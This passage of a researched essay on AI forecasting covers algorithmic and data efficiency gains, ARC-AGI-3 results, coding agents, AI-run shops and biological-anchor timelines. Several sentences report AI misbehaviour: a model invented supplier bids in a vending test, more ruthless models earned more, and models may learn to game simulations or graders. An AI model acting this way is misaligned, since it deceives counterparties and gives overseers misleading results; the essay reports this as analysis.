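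Then they put the changes together. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to the transformer from an older design, predicted a total of 21.7-fold. The actual gain was 7.9-fold. For four of the later changes alone, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the result 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T ever did, because nothing else in it suits the engine, and a mechanic who judged by that test would give engine improvements too much credit. (The shortfall is less certain than it looks. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes gave 2.7-fold and the whole set 5.9-fold.)

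They added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better datasets, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each piece of text uses only part of the network. This brought the total to only about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the gap. Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text word by word and carries a memory forward. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the performance level they used for the ablations and 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolate that it would be about 77-fold with the computing power of 2017,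 when the transformer appeared.

This happens because the two designs improve at different rates. In both, the loss falls towards a floor that no model can get below, and the distance from that floor shrinks as a power of the computation C. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain:

gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

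where C is the computation that the LSTM uses. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. An advantage of 7.9-fold at 10^16 operations would therefore become about 375-fold at 10^22, without anybody having changed the transformer at all.

If we compared each year's best transformer with an LSTM, much of the rapid algorithmic progress we saw would come from larger computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more computation. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have the same twofold advantage every year.

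The other large change in their accounts is known as the Chinchilla rebalancing. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model, use more text, or both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into size, so that a developer with ten times the computing power would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow equally, or about 3.2-fold each. The two recipes perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but the older one falls further behind as computing power grows beyond them.

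Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain and the rebalancing a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else they included produced a combined 2.6-fold gain. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two large changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000-fold figure might reflect better data, errors in the exponents or a long tail of small improvements.

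Raw computing power grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Combining the figures gives a rough account of where effective compute came from.

| Source of growth, roughly 2012 to 2023 | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 10,000,000 | 67% |
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 24% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 5% |
| Other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 4% |

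DeepMind's description of progress as the sum of many increments seems wrong for the algorithms in this reconstruction, but ordinary progress still accounts for most of the gains in the table. The rebalancing also counts as ordinary progress, since it corrected a setting that was wrong partly because the earlier experiments were too small.

It is less clear whether more computing power could have substituted for the transformer. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth and a 352-fold gain about four. By that measure, developers using LSTMs could eventually have caught up. But the measure counts only the number of operations. An LSTM has to process a passage in order, so a training run several hundred times larger might have taken far too long on any number of chips.

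### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, while the 2023 figures are for 1.3 × 10^22, around 100,000 times more. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. With measured performance at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder version of the test gave a range of 17-fold to over two million-fold. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the breakdown of the gain seems more reliable than its total size. Earlier versions of the paper, which extrapolated further, reported gains of more than 20,000-fold, and those figures still circulate.

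The gap between transformers and LSTMs might also have been smaller if LSTMs had been tuned as thoroughly. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers at large scale, but almost nobody has done this for LSTMs. Similarly, stochastic gradient descent was thought to be much worse than Adam for training transformers until later work with better settings found only a small difference.

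Other research suggests adding a third design change, mixture-of-experts, to the list of large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which its benefit also grows with scale. One estimate is sevenfold at 10^22 operations and another is twentyfold at only 10^20, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold benefit. If the higher estimates are right, mixture-of-experts accounts for much more of the past gains than their reconstruction assumed, and small tweaks account for even less.

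Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. That would favour the missing-idea hypothesis if general AI were far enough away to need a new architecture. But finding such ideas depends partly on ordinary progress. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that computing power makes scale-dependent ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible implementation might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, if not 1,000, and somebody would surely spot that. In a student-sized project, the effects of tuning could hide the advantage. On this view, buying more chips also helps find breakthroughs, but only those that somebody tries and whose advantage grows with scale.

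### Better data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly tested the contribution of better data, which none of these experiments did. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations each, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

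Better data produced a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. In 2019 the text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2025 the collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. This work is ordinary trial and error, in which a team tries a filter, trains a small model and checks its score.

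Patel and Han describe data and recipe gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their compute figures seem less consistent with this. The newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is about a third of the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same shortfall when they combined changes to the model.

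The 12-fold figure may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, but a very large one can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. If its developers filter too strictly, they run out of text and have to repeat what is left many times. Forethought mentions a paper that found filtering less and less useful as computation grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think their comparison understates the gain from the recipes, because much model research has gone into keeping large training runs from failing or running out of memory, and that benefit doesn't appear in a small experiment.

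Better data, though, explains progress in the last couple of years that scale-dependent algorithms cannot. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models improved over a year in which training computation hardly grew. An algorithm whose benefit comes from more computation should have added little in such a year, whereas better data could have added a lot. Part of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with about 3% of the computation, because it learned from BERT's answers. A small model trained this way needs much less computation, but the method helps less at the frontier, since somebody has to train the better model first.

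In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes AI progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to bigger models and datasets, but sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more since then. His examples include DeepSeek's new form of attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) and the Muon optimiser.

### After pretraining

The estimates so far mostly leave out what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) covers part of this. It estimates how much more training computation would have given the same improvement as enhancements such as better prompts, access to tools, and programs that choose among several answers. In Epoch AI's table of estimates, a single enhancement is usually equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold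 increase in training computation.

These gains seem much larger than the 1.2-fold and 1.4-fold gains in the ablations, but they apply to particular tasks. A calculator improves arithmetic as much as an enormous amount of extra training would, but it doesn't help with translation. Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake. Five fivefold gains would multiply to more than 3,000-fold, but the effects of changes inside a small transformer already overlap considerably, and two ways of catching the same reasoning errors will probably overlap more. Even so, most of these enhancements are ordinary by any definition and cost little to add.

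Reasoning models are the most important change since GPT-4. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the early ones improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, though they cost much more to run. Both Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI cite this estimate. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the frontier models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

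Their success also depended on years of ordinary progress. A model that never gets a correct answer learns nothing from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A developer who runs a thousand attempts per problem will almost never see a success. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in twenty, the same thousand attempts produce about fifty successes to learn from. Millidge makes this point when he calls the recent success of reinforcement learning substantially a breakthrough in data. Ho thinks the same training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Forethought suspects the benefits of this training keep growing with scale, but nobody has measured them as cleanly as the transformer's.

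If that is right, counting breakthroughs will mislead in both directions. Crediting a gain only to the new method leaves out the years of pretraining that made it work, while crediting it only to computing power and data leaves out the method.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a closer view of small improvements. Participants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each new record comes with its code and a note of what changed, so anyone can trace which changes reduced the training time.

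The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By late January 2025, after about twenty records, it was under three, and contestants have reduced it further since. That is a 15-fold improvement in eight months, averaging about 15% per record. No record in that period halved the previous time. Some records came from changes to the network or its settings, and others from plain engineering, such as using less precise arithmetic where precision didn't matter. The Muon optimiser, which Millidge mentions, first appeared in the contest and cut the time from about 31 minutes to 25.

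This is a real example of the pattern that DeepMind's report describes. The speedrun also avoids the problem with ablations, because each change had to work together with all the earlier ones. But the contest measures minutes on one kind of machine, and part of the gain comes from using that machine better. Because the model size is fixed, the contest also rewards tricks that work on one small model but may fail on a large one, and it can't reward ideas that help a small model little and a large one a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains in their reconstruction to the latter kind, so the speedrun probably makes progress at the frontier look more even than it was.

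### Base rates from other fields

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often progress comes in large jumps. AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Christiano, searched that history for such jumps and measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century on at least one metric, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons were among the ten, since they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

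Jumps of that size therefore happen, but they are rare relative to the number of technologies people have improved. They are probably less common among technologies in general than in the collection, because the researchers looked for likely cases instead of choosing technologies at random.

The transformer would qualify as a large jump if one measured only algorithms, but as about two years of progress if one measured what models could do. A 77-fold gain is less than two years of growth in effective compute, at 11.25-fold a year, and about four years of growth from algorithms alone, at threefold a year. But the threefold rate already includes the transformer. The smaller algorithmic changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction came to 2.6-fold over about eleven years, and at that rate a 77-fold gain would have taken around fifty years.

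Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has used citations to argue that AI research is no more uneven than other research. In every field, a few papers receive a large share of the citations and most receive hardly any. The distributions look much alike once they are adjusted for each field's average number of citations. If progress in AI came in unusually large lumps, he would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He therefore expects AI to advance as most fields do, with some important ideas and many lesser ones.

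Citations are a rough guide to the size of AI gains, because they measure how much attention a paper gets rather than how much computation it saves. A paper can collect thousands of citations because it is the standard reference, while a trick that every company uses may get none if nobody publishes it. Hanson's argument is also compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that one change accounts for 72% of a decade's measured efficiency gains. If every field's gains are very unequal, that could be a normal result. It would then be weak evidence that AI is special, and equally weak evidence that AI can keep progressing without another change that large.

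## Whether something essential is missing

The transformer alone accounts for most of the measured gains from better algorithms, so general AI could plausibly need another idea with as large an effect. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who hold this view usually name an ability that today's models lack and argue that more chips, data and tuning can't supply it.

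### What current models may lack

A language model stops learning when its training ends, and every user gets the same fixed network. The model can read notes on what happened yesterday, but a new employee does more than reread notes and keeps getting better at the job for months. A bigger model trained the same way will also stop learning when its training ends. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on the Second Thoughts blog from about 2023, gives this as a reason to doubt that scaling will produce anything like AGI. Its author knew of no argument that more neurons and training data would somehow give a model long-term memory.

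AI systems also need far more experience than people do. A learner in Florida must log 50 supervised hours at the wheel before getting a licence. The software in Waymo's driverless taxis has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, or hundreds of human lifetimes, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, based his definition of intelligence on this difference. He argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that with enough data developers can train a system to almost any level of skill at one task. By that definition, more data can raise a score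 without making the system more intelligent.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In his view, text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching things. Video contains more of it, but a system that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation on unpredictable details. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the approach. Transformer reports that supporters of world models also think language models are unreliable on long office tasks because they predict cause and effect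 poorly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases outside them. Early on, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the network still put a 0 at the end when he gave it odd numbers, and training it on many more even numbers wouldn't have helped. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks models generalise much worse than people do. His work on AlexNet did a lot to persuade the field to scale up, but he now says the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

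The last ability is original insight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects scaling to be a large part of AGI but thinks one or two more big ideas may be necessary. One of his tests is whether a system that knew only the physics available to Einstein could come up with relativity. Training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote or getting the right answer, but doesn't directly reward finding a new way of looking at a problem. Such insights are rare even among the best researchers, so models have few examples to copy.

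All these arguments start from how a system is built or trained and conclude that a larger one will fail in the same way. Such conclusions have been wrong before. Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from its prompt, but in 2020 OpenAI found that it could pick up a simple task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, and that larger models did this better than small ones.

It's also hard to say which of these abilities would need a breakthrough. Google DeepMind announced work on world models at the start of 2025, and every large developer would like its models to learn on the job. But a team can make that its next goal and still have no idea how to reach it.

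### Invention by jumps

Thane Ruthenis, who doubts that language models will scale to AGI, has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular missing ability. He accepts that small steps can add up to something new in evolution and in the training of a neural network. Both processes adjust a common material, the genome or the network's parameters, and a path of small changes connects one design to another, with every design along the way working well enough to keep. He thinks technology has no such material, so inventors have to search for new designs in jumps. For example, nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by modifying TNT.

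His example from AI was the move from simple, fully connected networks to transformers. Critics replied that the transformer drew heavily on earlier work. Translation researchers had already been using attention, its central mechanism, for about three years, and other parts came from elsewhere. The critics added that a graph of how well language models predict text shows no jump when transformers were introduced, and at most a change of slope. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

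Ruthenis then partly withdrew the claim about a common material and kept a narrower one, that the best technology for a job is often replaced by one that developed separately. Cars replaced horses, for example, but horse breeders contributed nothing to the car. He expects general AI to come from research that is out of favour today, and to look like a gradual development only afterwards. He also pointed out that designs can change abruptly while performance improves smoothly. His critics' own examples support this, since the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia. If new designs usually start out this bad, smooth progress in AI capabilities is little evidence about whether a different design will eventually take over.

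The history of the aeroplane doesn't clearly support him, though. The Wright brothers reached powered flight through small improvements to gliders, testing one each year from 1900 to 1902 and adding an engine in 1903. Small improvements to the wrong kind of system won't produce general AI, but this argument gives no way to tell whether language models are the wrong kind.

### What happened to earlier obstacles

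We can judge claims about missing abilities by looking at how earlier claims turned out. In 2022 LeCun said he thought a language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. Within about a year GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this.

This refutes the claim that such facts can't be learned from text, but it doesn't show that a model that can describe the table could also clear it. Language models have been trained on driving manuals and still can't drive a car. LeCun's broader view could therefore still be right, but one of his reasons for it, which he held very confidently, was wrong.

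ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning from little experience. A player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

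That figure comes from the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it has written. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, and 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7%, although people often compared Sol's score with the 99.9%.

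OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation. Part of what looked like an inability to learn therefore arose because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, a problem that ordinary engineering can fix.

ARC Prize had expected that even if AI eventually solved the games, people would still need fewer actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also wrote itself a compact notation for each game, with the positions of objects and the rules for how they interact. When it could run code, it built small programs that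 predicted what would happen next and checked the predictions against the game. At least for small games, that looks a lot like the world models LeCun wants and the symbolic rules Marcus wants.

The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems can't work out new rules from a little experience. But before its first move, Astra already had far more experience than any person, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. A person who had played thousands of similar games would also need fewer actions. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and solving one doesn't change the network. ARC Prize calls Astra a step-function change in frontier capabilities but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

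Coding agents are the most commercially important case. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Between those two statements, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and tens of thousands of programmers found that it could do substantial projects alone. In the months before, people had suggested in prominent interviews that AI wouldn't do significant jobs until it could learn continually, became a hundred times more reliable or got some other major new design. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours saw no progress on any of these. The best explanation he knew was that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again, and that agents had become unlikely enough to fail at any one step of a long task that delegating to them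 saved time.

Wiblin's explanation doesn't quite fit his claim that no blocker had moved, because reliability was on the list of blockers and it improved. It makes more sense to say that ordinary progress reduced one named obstacle and that the others turned out not to matter for this work. He could also see only what companies had published. The agents refute the view that useful work over many hours has to wait for continual learning, but doing a whole job may still have to. They also succeeded first in the field where a computer can most easily check the work.

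The evidence on original insight is mixed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. According to 80,000 Hours, the model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, ruled out all but one, and persisted with that. The ingredients were all in the literature, but few people had looked for a disproof because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. One who had started down the same route gave up when it became too complicated. Wiblin would have found a sudden reframing of the problem more informative. By July OpenAI had also credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. These results show that language models can do more than repeat known results. Most human mathematics also consists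 of patiently applying known tools, so it isn't clear how much research needs a sudden reframing.

Sceptics can answer that each solved problem shows how much of the task people had overlooked. *The AI Progress Paradox* makes this its main point, comparing AGI to self-driving cars. Engineers couldn't discover the problems emergency vehicles cause until their cars could stay in a lane, and nobody foresaw pranksters disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The essay also argues that the tasks AI had mastered by 2023 all required no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and that a person could do them in a few minutes without going back to revise.

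Coding agents have since overcome the second limit by revising their work for hours, but the first remains. The human times for METR's software tasks come from people who are new to the code, and Wiblin notes that somebody who knew it well might take as little as a tenth of the time. So the essay was partly right, though sceptics who use its argument still need to say which success would change their minds.

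### Long, poorly specified work

The best current evidence for a gap comes from messy work, in which a person has to decide what to pay attention to, waits weeks or months for the results, and even then may not know whether the decision was right.

Models do very well on office tasks that somebody else has defined. OpenAI's GDPval consists of computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. In September 2025 the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, 80,000 Hours reports. The later graders were AI models, which may rate other models' answers too highly, but less than a year earlier they had preferred the human answers.

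Running a business is much harder for AI models. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Wiblin, models typically finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000.

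The best models earn about a sixth of the human figure, but that is ten times what they earned a year earlier, and another tenfold rise would take them past it. Neither comparison is very solid. The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, and the best strategy is an odd one that involves talking suppliers down until the stock is almost free and selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Wiblin thinks any sensible human player would work this out, which the models fail to do. Some recent models also score lower because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, partly by inventing supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

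Andon Labs also has AI agents running two real businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts like a chief executive and passes purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents. People do the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs them.

The shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, advertised the jobs and held about 20 interviews. After five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue was about $20,000, and the AI cost about the same. Monthly sales of about $4,000 don't cover the $7,500 rent. Luna was asking $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25.

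Luna's record as a manager shows the problem more clearly. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna acted only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reported that in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged "no issue". Luna could apply the rule once somebody pointed to it, but it failed to notice, among everything else going on, that the rule was relevant.

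The café in Stockholm has done worse. Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Its agent, Mona, was running on Google's Gemini in April (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). Mona dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, found an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to Andon Labs' account as quoted by Willison (2026).

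A newer model hasn't made the café profitable. In November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. By then Mona was using a more recent OpenAI model, according to a second-hand account in Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Over the summer it had stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were going to waste, and kept only wrapped chocolate balls. A barista described groups of office workers who came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Mona had reduced waste, which was easy to measure, but lost customers who didn't appear in the sales records because they bought nothing.

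Two businesses are a tiny sample, and neither has a matching shop with a human manager for comparison. Most new cafés run by people also fail, and rents in San Francisco are very high. Wiblin mainly concluded that the businesses exist and more or less work, and he thinks AI has gone from failing catastrophically at messy work to merely failing. If the shops became profitable against human competitors, he would take that as a strong sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

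AA-Briefcase is closer to ordinary office work. It gives a model about a month's work in a field such as product management or industry strategy, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. When the benchmark launched, around the start of July 2026, the best model, Fable 5, fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

A score of 3% can result from small error rates, because they compound over many requirements just as they do over many steps. If a task has 30 independent requirements (an invented figure), a model that meets each one 89% of the time will meet them all only 3% of the time. At 97.7%, it would succeed half the time. A score of 3% could therefore mean that a model is a few ordinary improvements away from doing the work, or that it consistently misses the same difficult requirement, and only the pattern of failures would show which.

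### From checkable to uncheckable work

Whether something essential is missing depends largely on why models are so much better at writing code than at running cafés. Software comes with the automatic tests that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs. A café produces one profit figure a month, which also depends on the weather, and nobody can rerun the month a thousand times with different menus.

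Training on code and mathematics still changes the same network that runs the café. A model that learns to check its work and abandon a failing plan while repairing software might do the same with a staff rota. If these skills carry over well, more of this training could eventually be enough for messy work too, but if they carry over badly, it will produce models that are superhuman at programming and still mediocre at management. Wiblin counts how well such skills carry over among the four biggest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it decades later.

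How long known methods would take depends heavily on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Suppose the time horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months, and each doubling brings *s* doublings on uncheckable tasks. Suppose also that models can now do an hour of uncheckable work, which is a guess, and need to do a month of it, or about 167 working hours. That takes 7.4 doublings. If *s* is 1, they need about two and a half years. If *s* is 0.5, they need five years, and if it is 0.1, nearly 25. With *s* that low, known methods might be enough in principle, but somebody would have plenty of time to find a better one first.

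Nobody outside the companies seems to know what *s* is. Some evidence suggests it's above zero. OpenAI's o1, which learned from problems with checkable answers, also got better at legal reasoning, and models have improved on GDPval and Vending-Bench 2. But developers improved pretraining over the same period, and they can train models directly on office work, with experts or other models as graders, so the gains can't all be credited to spillover. Greenblatt observes that models' judgement is improving more slowly than their coding, which would fit a value between 0 and 1 but doesn't narrow it down much.

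A developer could measure how reinforcement learning on code and mathematics alone affects a model's work on uncheckable tasks. It would give several copies of one pretrained model different amounts of this training, then have experts grade their work on uncheckable tasks without knowing which copy produced it. 80,000 Hours suggests that the companies may already know the answer from their own experiments, but Wiblin had seen no published results as of July 2026. He also knew of no way to test whether the gap between clean and messy work was growing or shrinking, partly because it's unclear what it would mean to be 20% better at one and 10% better at the other.

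Developers can also try to make messy work checkable. Vending-Bench 2 does this by scoring the final bank balance, which a program can read, and a company could train a model on thousands of simulated years. But the model may learn how to win the simulation rather than how to run a business. Cheap Doritos and invented bids work in the simulation, but a real supplier would stop answering. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says more ruthless models made more profit in its tests, according to etailment. Some of the weak results may therefore reflect how developers want their models to behave rather than what the models can do. An AI grader can score a strategy document, but the model may then learn to write whatever gets a high score.

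If spillover is weak, developers could still make ordinary progress by building a good simulation or grader for one kind of work after another. That would be slow, and it would work badly for jobs where nobody can say what a good result looks like. A café owner can learn something useful from a single bad month, and a method that let models learn from so little feedback would be a strong candidate for the missing idea.

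## What dates follow if ordinary progress is enough

If ordinary progress is enough, a forecaster who wants a date for general AI needs a measure of progress, the level that the measure has to reach, and a growth rate. When growth is exponential, the wait is

years = log(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A quantity that grows tenfold a year will reach a threshold a thousand times its current level in three years. If the real threshold is ten times higher, it will take four. But people disagree a great deal about what to measure and what level of it would mean general AI.

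### Thresholds taken from the brain

The oldest method estimates when computers will match the human brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method and arrived at the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a story about superhuman AI arriving within a few years, calls this a surprisingly good track record. That seems generous, since only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong.

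In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed version called biological anchors. She asked how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than how much it takes to run one. She used several reference points from nature:

- the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime
- the computation evolution performed to produce the brain
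- a neural network with as many parameters as the brain or the genome has.

For a network the size of the brain, Cotra also had to guess how much computation each training example would require. Her thresholds ranged from 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52, at the high end of the evolution anchor. She weighted each anchor and estimated when somebody could afford the computation, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and more willingness to spend.

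Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI's review of such models puts her median at 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, so this isn't exactly a forecast of general AI.

The anchors span 10^24 to 10^52, or 28 powers of ten. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as in the DeepMind estimate, crossing that range would take 28 years, and nobody expects such fast growth to last that long. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the weights given to the anchors, which were judgements that no experiment could check.

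In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, while keeping the same basic model. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough. The first change altered what she was forecasting, and the second moved her towards the ordinary-progress hypothesis. A reader who already accepted that hypothesis therefore had less reason to move their own estimate by ten years.

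Developers have since trained many models with more than 10^24 operations, and none has had an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the lowest thresholds. But computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than expected, so any given threshold would be reached sooner. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson kept the same kind of threshold and added the effect of AI on research. It gave 2040 with his original settings, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project.

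Cotra, who now works at METR, bases her recent views on how AI models perform. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

### How METR measures a time horizon

By 2025, AI models could do enough real work for forecasters to extrapolate their abilities directly. Many use the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

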